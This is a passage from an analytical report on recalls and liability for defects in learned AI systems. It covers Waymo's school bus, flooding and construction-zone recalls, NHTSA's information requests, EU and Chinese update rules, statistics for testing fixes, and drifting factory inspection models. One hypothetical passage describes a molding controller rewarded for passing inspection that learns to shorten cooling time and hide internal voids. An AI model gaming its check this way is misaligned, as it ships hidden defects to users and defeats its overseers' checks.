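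NHTSA has a strong argument under *Carburetors* because the danger is serious and bound to recur. The agency's guidance adds that a defect that is "systematic" and "prevalent" in a class of vehicles is on its face an unreasonable risk, a rule that would cover nearly every learned error. NHTSA cites *Pitman Arms* for this rule but doesn't mention that it comes from Judge Harold Leventhal's partial dissent. The majority agreed with much of his opinion but did not adopt this rule, so a manufacturer could fairly question how much authority it has.

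A maker could also point out that GM had admitted the defects in *Pitman Arms* and *Carburetors*. In *Wheels*, the court accepted that makers don't have to build vehicles that never fail. Every trained driving model makes some errors that it would repeat in the same scene, so if every repeatable error counted as a defect, every such model would be defective.

Leventhal suggested a more useful test in the same opinion. A systematic defect can be shown by an unusually high failure rate on the road, or by tests in which failure is likely "under normally encountered circumstances". Stopped school buses and low sun on a wet road are both normal circumstances. A detector that misses 1 pedestrian in 50 in that light would probably count as defective under this test, even if its overall record was good. A pedestrian thrown into the car's path is not a normal circumstance, so a case like Cruise's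 would have to rest on the severity of the harm and the near certainty that it would happen again.

Evidence that a maker's fleet crashes less often than human drivers, even with the defect, should carry little weight in a recall. GM could not have defended a carburetor that caught fire by showing that the same cars had excellent brakes, and NHTSA can require a repair without taking the safer fleet off the road.

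### What NHTSA asked Waymo

By November 2025 the school bus investigation had expanded beyond Atlanta. Topka wrote in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. The district wanted the cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school, and NHTSA asked whether Waymo would comply.

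On December 3, NHTSA sent a formal list of 12 requests, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Some, such as those for complaints, lawsuits and test results, could apply to any product. Others show how an investigation changes when the suspected defect is in how a car behaves.

NHTSA defined the system under investigation to include software, hardware and data, "on or off the vehicle". For each incident, it asked for the software version in enough detail to identify individual updates. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate how often encounters led to the 19 violations.

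NHTSA required Waymo to supply video of each violation, including at least 30 seconds before and after it. NHTSA also wanted a combined rendering of the car's planned paths and its predictions of what other road users would do. Those outputs can help show whether the car failed to recognize the bus or recognized it and proceeded anyway. If remote staff were involved, NHTSA wanted video of their involvement too.

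In one request, NHTSA asked Waymo to briefly explain each decision that led to a violation. If the video did not make the behavior clear, Waymo was to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. These explanations may be incomplete or wrong, as may those from the tools that experts use in lawsuits. But NHTSA could check Waymo's explanations against the recordings, and it also asked for the simulations and analyses behind Waymo's conclusions.

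Another request covered every relevant software change since March 2020, including the versions before and after it and the reason for it. Waymo also had to describe relevant changes it might make in the next 120 days. An investigator could use this history to find out whether an update had introduced the behavior, as an update had in Cruise's bus collision.

None of the 12 requests mentions training data, labels or weights. The omission fits the legal test, but the agency has a harder time judging whether a repair has addressed the cause of the behavior or only the scenes already on video.

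Waymo had until January 20, 2026 to answer the letter, with civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows that the company filed a recall on December 10, a week after the letter.

### Earlier recalls of driving software

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), about a car that dragged a pedestrian, is one of several filings, including Waymo's, that describe a car's behavior in detail but explain little or nothing about what caused it.

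| Recall | Systems or vehicles | Failure | Stated cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, February 2023 | 362,758 | Could enter intersections on a late yellow light, stop too briefly at stop signs, misjudge changes in the speed limit or go straight from a turn-only lane | Not reported | Remote software update |
| Cruise, April 2023 | 300 | Could expect an articulated bus to keep moving after its rear section hid the front | Not reported | New software release |
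| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Could try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground | Not reported | Update to the collision detection software |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Could mispredict the motion of a towed vehicle | Not reported | New software release |
| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Could hit a utility pole | Low "damage score" for the pole and no hard road edge on the map | Software and map update |

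In the four filings with no reported cause, the maker does not state whether the behavior was learned or programmed. Even the pole filing does not specify whether training produced the low score. Some of these failures probably came from code that engineers wrote. Exponent's analysis traced the dragging to how the software used a pedestrian's last tracked position, which sounds like a written procedure. Tesla's 2022 recall filing on rolling stops was unusual because it listed the exact conditions its engineers had programmed.

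Two recalls in May 2025 concerned similar failures. Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems that might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 vehicles after an empty one collided with a car in Las Vegas. The vehicles' software could wrongly predict how a car approaching from the side would move, and Zoox updated it.

The missing causes matter less to a regulator than to an engineer. If a filing identifies the software release and the scene, NHTSA can find the affected cars and test the new version in that scene. But a narrow description can also leave part of the problem out of the recall. NHTSA opened its 2023 investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians in general. According to the NHTSA file, the agency closed the investigation with the November recall, which dealt only with what the cars did after a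 collision.

### Recalls in Europe and China

American makers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for problems afterwards. In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. If vehicles pose a serious risk or depart from the approved type, Regulation (EU) 2018/858 requires the maker to correct them immediately, with a recall if necessary, and to inform the authority that approved them. Authorities elsewhere in the EU can also act. The European Commission can impose measures across the EU market and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle.

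UN Regulation No. 156 governs software updates, and the EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The maker needs a certified process for managing updates and must assess each one before sending it. If an update changes something the authority approved, such as an automated steering function, the maker generally needs a new or extended approval first. Waymo could repair its whole fleet before it filed its first recall, but a European carmaker might have to wait for approval. The wait would leave a known danger on the road for longer but give someone outside the company a chance to catch a bad repair. However, approval tests cover a limited set of driving situations, so they could easily miss problems that an update causes in others.

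China explicitly treats some remote updates as recalls. Since 2020, its recall regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), has required makers to report remote updates and to file a recall plan if an update removes a safety defect. In February 2025, SAMR and the industry ministry tightened the rules to require makers to register an update before sending it out. A mandatory technical standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new models since January 1, 2026.

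The best-known example is the recall of 116,887 Xiaomi SU7 electric sedans, which SAMR announced in September 2025. Some of the cars might not adequately recognize, warn of or handle "extreme special scenarios" when highway driver assistance was on, which could cause a collision if the driver didn't intervene. Xiaomi would fix the cars with a free remote update. Three people had died in March when an SU7 hit a barrier at highway roadworks, seconds after its driver-assistance system had been in control, but SAMR did not attribute the recall to that crash.

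SAMR's description is vaguer than anything in the American filings above. An owner could not tell from it which scenes to avoid, and an outside expert would not know what to test. Xiaomi's recall of 30,931 SU7s that January was much more specific. A fault in how the software synchronized time could stop the parking assistant from detecting obstacles. Unlike a timing fault, a weakness in unusual scenes may have no short description, which is a reason to publish examples of the scenes instead of only a general phrase.

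### Whether a remote update is a recall

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the word "recall" for the February 2023 update "anachronistic and just flat wrong!", as Carsales reported. He has a point about ordinary language. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods, defines a recall as a measure to get a product back from consumers, and the update didn't require owners to return their cars. Owners might also ignore a letter about a faulty airbag if they keep hearing of recalls that require nothing from them.

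In American law, the important duties in a recall are to notify owners and remedy the defect, wherever the car is. Tesla sent out an update that improved Autopilot's detection of emergency vehicles' lights but did not file a recall. In October 2021, NHTSA told the company that a manufacturer must file a recall whenever an update fixes a safety defect.

Congress or NHTSA could rename recalls, perhaps to "safety software updates", and keep the same duties. Critics who also want to drop the duties have a weaker case. Tesla planned to mail letters to owners by April 15, 2023, and many cars might already have had the new software by then. For those owners, the letter would mainly serve to tell them that their car had been unsafe. Cruise and Waymo had no owners to write to, but without their recall reports, an injured person or a researcher might never have learned which software release could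 misjudge a bus or a towed truck.

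## Whether a software update repairs a learned defect

An engineer who replaces a driving model can't inspect the repair the way a mechanic can inspect a new axle, and has to judge it by how the cars behave afterwards. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In two cases, involving school buses and freeway construction zones, its cars kept making similar mistakes after the company had installed a repair.

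### A courtesy feature and a new prediction method

The school bus recall, number 25E084, covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. According to the company, this existing feature caused the problem only after the software release of August 20, 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The software could now treat a car waiting for a stopped school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car could then drive on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

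The feature and the prediction method may each be safe on their own. Keeping out of a bus's way is sensible, and the new method may well have been better at predicting what most road users would do. The engineers who checked the August release were checking a change to prediction, so they had no obvious reason to think about school buses. Waymo did not state in the filing whether training had produced the new predictions, though elsewhere it has described using trained models for prediction.

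Waymo changed the priorities so that the software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying still for a school bus with its signals on. It could instead have gone back to the old prediction method. The same update included other improvements to driving around school buses, which probably helped safety but make it harder to tell which change had which effect.

On September 22 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, but the company only later recognized it as the earliest known case of the problem. In October its engineers investigated why the cars were passing stopped school buses more often and traced the behavior to the August release. A safety committee decided on October 30 to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it across the fleet between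 November 5 and November 17.

Waymo linked the behavior to 12 traffic citations between September 25 and November 14 and knew of no collisions. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on December 2, after considering factors including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

### The January incident

Waymo believed the November updates had "meaningfully improved performance", according to Shepardson's *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also declined to suspend service around schools.

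Austin's school district disagreed. In a November 20 memo, its general counsel counted five violations since November 5 and demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until November 17 and some of the cars may have been running the old software. Later violations are harder to attribute to the old software, and School Transportation News reports that the district's total rose from 19 in November to 24 by the middle of January.

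NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of these incidents, which is now under federal investigation. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

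The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. A driver behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

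Based on the NTSB's account, this failure was different from the one in the recall. The car stopped and sent a query about the bus's signals, and nothing suggests that it had classified itself as being in the way. It moved because a person answered the query incorrectly. The November update could have worked as Waymo designed it and still not have prevented this.

Waymo could therefore argue that it had repaired the defect it reported. But its filing describes the defect as behavior, in which cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again too soon, and the January car did the same. A child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the car misjudged what the bus would do or relied on a mistaken worker, so a regulator has good reason to judge the repair by the behavior. An engineer trying to prevent the next incident still needs to distinguish the two causes.

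The worker's mistake is also only part of the explanation, because Waymo chose to let one remote worker's answer send the car past a bus. It could have required a second opinion, or made the car wait until the stop arms folded back, which would usually delay a passenger only briefly. The NTSB opened its inquiry on January 23, after the district had documented 23 violations, according to Education Week (2026). The agency is also investigating the other Austin incidents and has not determined a probable cause.

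### How a maker tests a fix

A maker usually starts by replaying recordings of the incidents to check that the old release repeats the mistake and the new one does not. Once the new release acts differently from the recording, a simulator takes over. The school bus test has to run until the stop arm folds back, because a release with this defect could pass every time if the test ended as soon as the car stopped.

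The original incidents are a weak test of the repair, because engineers have usually used them to develop the fix. If they retrained a model on those scenes, it may pass only because it memorized them. A better test uses stopped buses from streets and cities that were not used in the repair, and varies the light, the traffic and the position of the bus.

*Regression tests* check that a new release still does what earlier releases did well. The maker keeps a library of scenes and runs every candidate release through all of them. Suppose that, out of 50,000 scenes, a new release succeeds in 200 where the old one failed but fails in 60 where the old one succeeded. The new release succeeds in 140 more scenes overall, but someone still needs to look at the 60 new failures. If 40 of them involve cyclists, the release has probably acquired a new defect.

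Regression tests can catch only the failures that their library of scenarios reproduces. The August release would have failed a test that required the car to wait while a school bus's signals were on, if the simulated bus triggered the same mistaken prediction. Waymo did not describe its earlier tests in the filing and mentioned only "successful validation" of the fix.

In a *staged release*, the maker installs the new software on part of the fleet before the rest. If it chooses the cars at random, it can compare old and new software in the same weeks and on the same streets, which removes many other explanations for a change. It can also stop early if something goes wrong. But a short staged release says little about rare events. Waymo's 12 citations came over 51 days, or about 0.24 a day. If it updated the fleet at a steady pace over 12 days, an average of half the cars had the new software,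 and a useless fix would have led to about

0.24 × 12 × ½ ≈ 1.4

citations among the updated cars. The chance of seeing none at all would be e⁻¹·⁴, or roughly 25%. A clean record during those 12 days would have been nice to have, but it wouldn't have meant much.

That leaves *field monitoring*, in which the maker watches the whole fleet after the release. Monitoring is most convincing if something other than the car records the failures, since a car that doesn't recognize a bus's signals may not log a violation. Austin's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. The same software might appear to have a perfect record in a city without such cameras.

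### How many encounters it takes

Suppose updated cars meet n stopped school buses and never pass one illegally. As with the low-sun detector, the highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. But if the fleet meets 500 stopped school buses a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 still means a violation every two days on average.

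Each failure makes the limit worse:

| Failures observed | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | With 3,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 1 in 630 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 1 in 480 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 1 in 290 |

Passing tests based on every recorded incident is only weak evidence that an update repaired the defect. If Waymo had turned its 12 citations into 12 simulated scenes and the new release had passed them all, the result would still have been compatible with a 22% failure rate in similar scenes.

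A maker may claim only that failures have become rarer. This is easier to check, but chance can produce a surprisingly large fall. Suppose that 12 violations would be expected over a certain number of encounters if nothing had changed. The probability of exactly k violations is then

e⁻¹² × 12ᵏ / k!

Adding up the probabilities for k = 0 to 6 gives 4.6%, so a useless fix would appear to cut violations by half or more, from 12 to 6 or fewer, about once in 22 tries. It would appear to cut them to 8 or fewer about 15% of the time.

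Even those figures somewhat favor the maker, because they treat the 12 as an exactly known average, when it is a count from one period and subject to chance. If 12 violations occurred before the fix and 6 after it, with equal exposure, the chance of a split at least that favorable would be about 12% even if the fix had no effect. The count after the fix would have to fall to 4 before that chance dropped below 5%.

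Makers tend to issue fixes after an unusually bad run of violations, when the count is likely to fall even if the fix does nothing. A good fix can also fail the test. If an update halves the expected number of violations from 12 to 6, there is still about a 40% chance of seeing 7 or more.

One confirmed recurrence through the same mechanism disproves a claim that a failure can no longer happen, without any of this arithmetic. That is a reason to investigate each later incident individually as well as count them.

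### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) gives the query's number, RQ26006, and reports that NHTSA marked the total incident count as confidential.

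Bot Mutiny reports that Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March". St-Pierre (2026) reports the same reply in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* and writes that the investigation covers nearly three quarters of the company's fleet.

Most of the incidents came after the fix, but that may be because the period after it was longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the fix. Perhaps 35 more school weeks, allowing for holidays, passed before the query opened. If the weekly rate of incidents had stayed the same, roughly 80% of them (35 of every 44) would have come after the fix. The agency hasn't published the actual share. If it were 55%, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 70%. If it were 90%, the rate would have more than doubled.

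Waymo's reply makes the November update look less effective in this comparison. If the incidents did stop after March, those that followed the update occurred within about 15 school weeks, and an unchanged rate would put about 63% of all incidents in that period. A 55% share would then mean that the rate fell by only about a quarter. The improvement would have come mainly from whatever Waymo changed later, with relatively little from the fix named in the recall.

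These figures are rough, and the number of school weeks is a crude measure of exposure. The fleet was growing, so a constant number of incidents would have meant a falling rate for each car. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. Not every incident leads to a citation, which requires a camera or a police officer and a city willing to issue it. NHTSA needs the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered in each period, which it requested in December 2025.

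The counts probably differ for similar reasons. Austin reported 19 violations in November 2025 and Atlanta's public schools recorded another six, but Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. Some violations may never have led to a citation. Some may also have had a different cause, in which case no repair of the courtesy feature could have stopped them. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing the street.

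NHTSA's query is not a finding that the fix failed, but on the public evidence, Waymo has not really answered the agency's question. Even if the company is right that its cars now behave well around school buses, the recall's remedy could still have been inadequate.

### Keeping the cars away from floods

A maker can also reduce a danger without changing the model, by limiting where and when the cars drive. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo, the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. Waymo's recall, number 26E026, covered 3,791 driving systems.

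Waymo restricted the fleet on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars out of more conditions in which they might meet a flooded road with faster traffic. It reported this as an interim remedy and had not finished developing the final one when it filed the recall on May 6. Transport Topics quotes the company as promising "additional software safeguards". NHTSA still marked the remedy as not supplied in its letter acknowledging the recall, and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the remedy.

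A company can impose a limit of this kind without knowing why the car drove into the water, and without retraining that could damage some other behavior. Anyone with the trip records can check whether the cars obeyed the limit. It is also quick to impose, which matters a great deal in a week of storms.

But the defect is still there. If the limits prevent 95% of encounters with flooded roads, the cars will drive into 95% fewer floods, but a car that meets one will behave as before. Flash floods are hard to predict, so some cars probably will meet one. Waymo can restrict its cars quickly because it owns them and decides which trips they take. A company that had sold the same software to private owners would find it harder to tell them not to drive to work in heavy rain.

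Limits also change what a good safety record means. If the cars never go near a flood, a year without incidents shows that the limits work but is no evidence of how the model would handle one, because n in the rule of three is zero.

### The construction zones

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones involved both kinds of remedy. The recall (26E035) covered 3,871 systems that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of events up to July, and later reports cover what followed.

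| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six cases, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Freeway limits until it had improved how it tracked and responded to closures |
| May 18 | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Freeway limits, then new software from June 16 and a return to freeways from June 25 |
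| October 1 to November 6 | Eight cases of cars in closed freeway lanes | An update on November 6 to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes closed off with cones | No freeway trips while it develops a remedy |

Waymo said the incidents up to May may have happened because its cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone needs better perception, but one that recognizes it and drives in anyway, perhaps to get away from a truck, needs different priorities.

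The June software addressed both problems. It improved recognition, gave construction zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in such a zone. The slowdown is a sensible precaution because it can help even if the other two changes don't fully work. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo had just begun installing this software when it first filed the recall on June 17. It finished on June 29 and filed the amended version that NHTSA published in July.

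The construction zone filing, like the school bus and flooding filings, leaves the form's field for the cause empty, so a search of a recall database by cause would find none of the three. The school bus filing does explain the cause in its description of the defect, and the explanation is one of the clearest any robotaxi company has given. The construction zone filing gives the two possible reasons in its description of the defect and again in the chronology. The flooding filing describes what the car did but gives no reason for it.

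In mid-November the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in California, barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department cited three cars that had driven into construction zones near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass a Highway Patrol car that was slowing traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that a spokesperson called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

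On November 19, Waymo filed two more recalls. The first, number 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. The second concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had finished the repair for the second recall on November 6. A good test of that repair would hide the officer at different moments, because the car may already have obeyed officers in plain view before the update.

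The public evidence on the closed-lane recall doesn't establish that the June fix failed. Claims Journal reports that Waymo attributes the new incidents to unusual circumstances. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, crediting it to the California regulator but linking to the recall filing. That resembles the recognition problem of the spring. But a closed lane isn't always a construction zone, and the new recall includes Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems, while the earlier one was limited to the fifth. Waymo may have repaired one weakness and then run into another, lost some of the June improvement in a later release, or never fixed the problem properly.

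The same tests could help separate these explanations. If the June release fails when Waymo replays the autumn incidents, its fix never covered those scenes. If the June release handles them and the October release fails, an update in between made the software worse. Replaying the May incidents with the October software would show whether the original repair still worked.

Counting incidents is particularly misleading here. There were 13 in the spring and 11 in the autumn, but 12 of the spring incidents happened on just two days. Cars with the same software that reach the same badly marked closure on the same night are likely to make the same mistake, so the spring incidents may be closer to three independent events than to 13. A quiet month afterwards might only mean that no road crew had set out cones in a pattern that triggers the mistake. The school bus calculation, in which 12 violations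 would be expected by chance, assumes that each violation is independent. Applied to construction zones, it would make a fix look far better tested than it was.

The November 6 update was an especially clear disappointment because it was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, and three cars drove into closed lanes three days later. Waymo might reasonably say that the update worked in part, since it may have reduced the cars' exposure to closed lanes without eliminating it. But the three incidents were enough for a regulator to conclude that road workers were not safe that week.

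### Tesla's Autopilot remedy

NHTSA had already questioned a large software remedy in 2024, though that one was meant to change drivers' behavior. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because Autopilot might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended use of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

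In April 2024 NHTSA closed its long investigation of Autopilot and opened a recall query, RQ24009. Cars with the update had continued to crash, at least 20 by May, and NHTSA's first tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out further updates that seemed to address related problems, but had not included them in the recall.

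Twenty crashes among 2 million cars don't prove that the remedy failed. Some would have happened even with a perfectly attentive driver, and the number means little without the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update. A more serious criticism is that drivers have to opt in. Suppose a setting halves the risk for everyone who uses it, but only 40% of drivers turn it on. The overall risk then falls by only 20%, so a study comparing updated cars with cars without the update would understate how well the setting works for drivers who use it.

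Replay is also much less useful for this kind of remedy because, as in the Key Largo crash, it can't show how a driver would have behaved. Tesla would have to measure how real drivers respond, for instance by comparing how long they look away from the road with the old and new warnings. It would have to keep measuring, because people get used to warnings. NHTSA's query was still open in October 2025, a year and a half after it began.

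## Defects caused by adaptive AI on the production line

A learned system in a factory can injure people who never come near it, through defects in the products they use. Factories use such systems in two main ways. A *process-control model* sets the conditions under which a machine works, such as the current of a welder, the pressure in a plastic mold, the laser power of a 3D printer or the feed rate of a chemical batch, and can cause a defect in the product. An *inspection model* examines the finished item, usually through a camera, and accepts or rejects it, so it can let a defective item through.

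### How a bad part leaves the factory

Suppose a controller keeps a welder at constant heat with the help of an infrared sensor, and the aging sensor reads 1% higher each week. The controller lowers the power to keep the reading steady. After ten weeks the real heat has fallen to

1 / 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 0.905

of its original level. The welds are getting weak, but the factory's records show a perfectly stable process. A simple controller without any AI would make the same mistake. With continued learning, the way the controller responds to a reading can change too, so an engineer who tested it in January may not know what it will do in June.

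A badly chosen objective can also produce flawed parts. If a molding controller earns a reward for every part that passes inspection, it may learn to shorten the cooling time. That could leave hollow spots inside the plastic, where the inspection camera can't see them, so the pass rate would stay high.

Many inspection models learn what a normal part looks like and reject anything too different. But the appearance of normal parts can change over time. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) gives the example of a factory that inspects magnetic tiles while its sensors age, the light shifts with the seasons and new batches of material arrive. A model that is no longer updated may slowly lose accuracy under these conditions. A model that keeps learning can adapt, but if it learns from the parts it has accepted, it may start to treat a gradually worsening flaw as normal. *InCLAD*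 (2026), a benchmark for inspection models that learn new products one after another, cautions that errors can accumulate if nobody carefully monitors changes in production.

The model's confidence may not reveal its errors. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) examined cases in which a model that checks used parts was confident but wrong. The paper suggests that the model may not recognize some kinds of wear. It may also have learned to associate certain surface marks with defects, and so rejected a slightly worn casting that was still good.

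### Experiments with drifting models

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change that makes a model less accurate than it was in testing. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured its effect on three inspection models. Each score below is the percent chance that a model rates a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50.

| Model | Industrial parts, original images | Same parts, simulated changes | Engine blades, original conditions | Engine blades, real changes |
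|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 91.6 | 74.4 | 71.9 | 70.3 |
| RD | 90.7 | 48.6 | 80.7 | 77.0 |
| MMR | 91.2 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 81.8 |

The simulated changes, which included blur, noise and shifts in color and perspective, made one model slightly worse than guessing. The real changes, in lighting, background and camera angle, lowered performance by only 1.6 to 3.7 points. The simulated changes were probably harsher than a well-run factory would allow, so the smaller losses are the better guide to ordinary drift.

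Adjusting a model's alarm threshold may hide drift without correcting it. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) tested a model that monitors an industrial test plant for staged attacks. The model was trained on 2015 data and did worse on data from later years. After it was recalibrated with 2017 data, its false alarm rate held steady on the 2019 data, but it no longer detected the attacks well. One of the 2019 datasets contained few attacks, so it is a poor measure of detection. The result still points to a danger for factories, because staff notice false alarms when good parts pile up in the reject bin, but can ship a defective part without knowing that the model missed the flaw.

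Retraining worked better in that experiment, but a model that retrains itself can still lose accuracy when the process moves beyond the conditions it learned from. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) used a model of a metal 3D printer that updates itself during a build. At step 4,871 its drift alarm went off, although the researchers had not disturbed the process. The printer's nozzle rises as the part grows, and the model had mostly learned from a limited region lower down, so it was less accurate for the layers that came next. Another update improved its predictions.

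*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that industrial data fluctuate too much for fixed alarm thresholds, and uses a method that adjusts to changing conditions. That should reduce false alarms, but any alarm that keeps updating what counts as normal could miss slow deterioration.

### Why the injured person's case is simpler

Suppose an inspection model accepts a cracked brake disc, the disc breaks and a driver is hurt. A metallurgist can examine the pieces and testify that the crack was there before the crash. The driver doesn't have to explain why the model missed it, or even know that the factory used AI.

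Under US law, the disc has a manufacturing defect because it departs from the maker's own drawing. The maker can't escape liability by proving that its inspection catches 99% of cracks. In the EU, the public is entitled to expect brake discs that don't break in normal use. The development risk defense is unlikely to help the maker. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 1995, in a case about an exploding mineral water bottle, that the defense does not cover manufacturing faults in individual items, even undetectable ones. That ruling concerned the old law, but the new German act keeps the defense in similar terms.

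The claim gets harder if the item no longer exists, as when a patient has swallowed the bad tablet. Drug makers have to keep samples from each batch, which normally solves this problem. But if a controller changed the conditions partway through the batch, the stored sample may be sound even though the patient's tablet was not. The claimant would then need the factory's records.

Design can also become an issue if the model changes a property that the drawing doesn't specify. If a controller makes a plastic toy more brittle and nobody had set a limit on brittleness, the maker could argue that the toy matches its design. A claimant in an American court might then have to prove that a safer design was possible.

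After the first disc breaks, the maker has to find the other bad discs, and it may want the company that supplied the model to pay for the recall. Its chances of recovering that money depend largely on their contract and on whether it can show from its records that the supplier's model passed the bad discs.

### Finding the affected parts

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 brake discs a week, and 0.5% of them, or 500, have cracks. The inspection model detects 99% of the cracked discs before an update and 95% after it.

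| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked discs made | 500 | 500 |
| Rejected | 495 | 475 |
| Shipped | 5 | 25 |

The detection rate has fallen by only four percentage points, but five times as many cracked discs now reach customers. The factory could easily miss the change because rejections fall only from 495 to 475 a week, and a count of that size varies by about √495 ≈ 22 from week to week by chance.

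The factory could have caught the problem by testing the update on 300 discs that it knew were cracked. The old model would miss about 3 of them and the new one about 15. If the factory blocked any update that missed more than 6, an update this bad would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

Suppose nobody ran that test, and the factory used the old model for 26 weeks and the new one for 4 before a disc broke. It shipped 26 × 5 = 130 cracked discs under the old model and 4 × 25 = 100 under the new one. How many discs it has to recall depends on what it recorded.

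| Records | Discs to recall | Cracked discs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to show which model inspected a disc | About 3,000,000 | 230 |
| Model version for each disc | About 400,000 | 100 |
| Model version and inspection image for each disc | At most about 4,100 | At least 80 |

The factory can run the old model on the stored images of every disc that the new model accepted. The old model would have missed 20 of the 2,000 cracked discs made in those four weeks, so it would find at least 80 of the 100 that escaped. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the good discs, the factory would have to recall about 4,000 good discs too. At 2 megabytes each, 400,000 images would fit on one ordinary hard drive.

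A narrow recall may not be enough. The update explains why the number of cracked discs rose, but the 130 from before it are as dangerous as the later ones, and checking only the images from the last four weeks could leave up to 20 more on the road. For a part this important, a regulator could reasonably demand the recall of all 3 million. The narrower recall is easier to defend for a flaw that rarely hurts anyone.

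The version number may also not be enough, because two inspection stations with the same model can perform differently if one has a dirty lens. A useful record would link each disc's serial number to the station, camera settings, rejection threshold and the model's score. For a process-control model, it would include the actual temperature, power and timing. A model that learns from every disc effectively becomes a new version each time, so the factory would have to save copies at regular intervals and accept some uncertainty about what happened in between.

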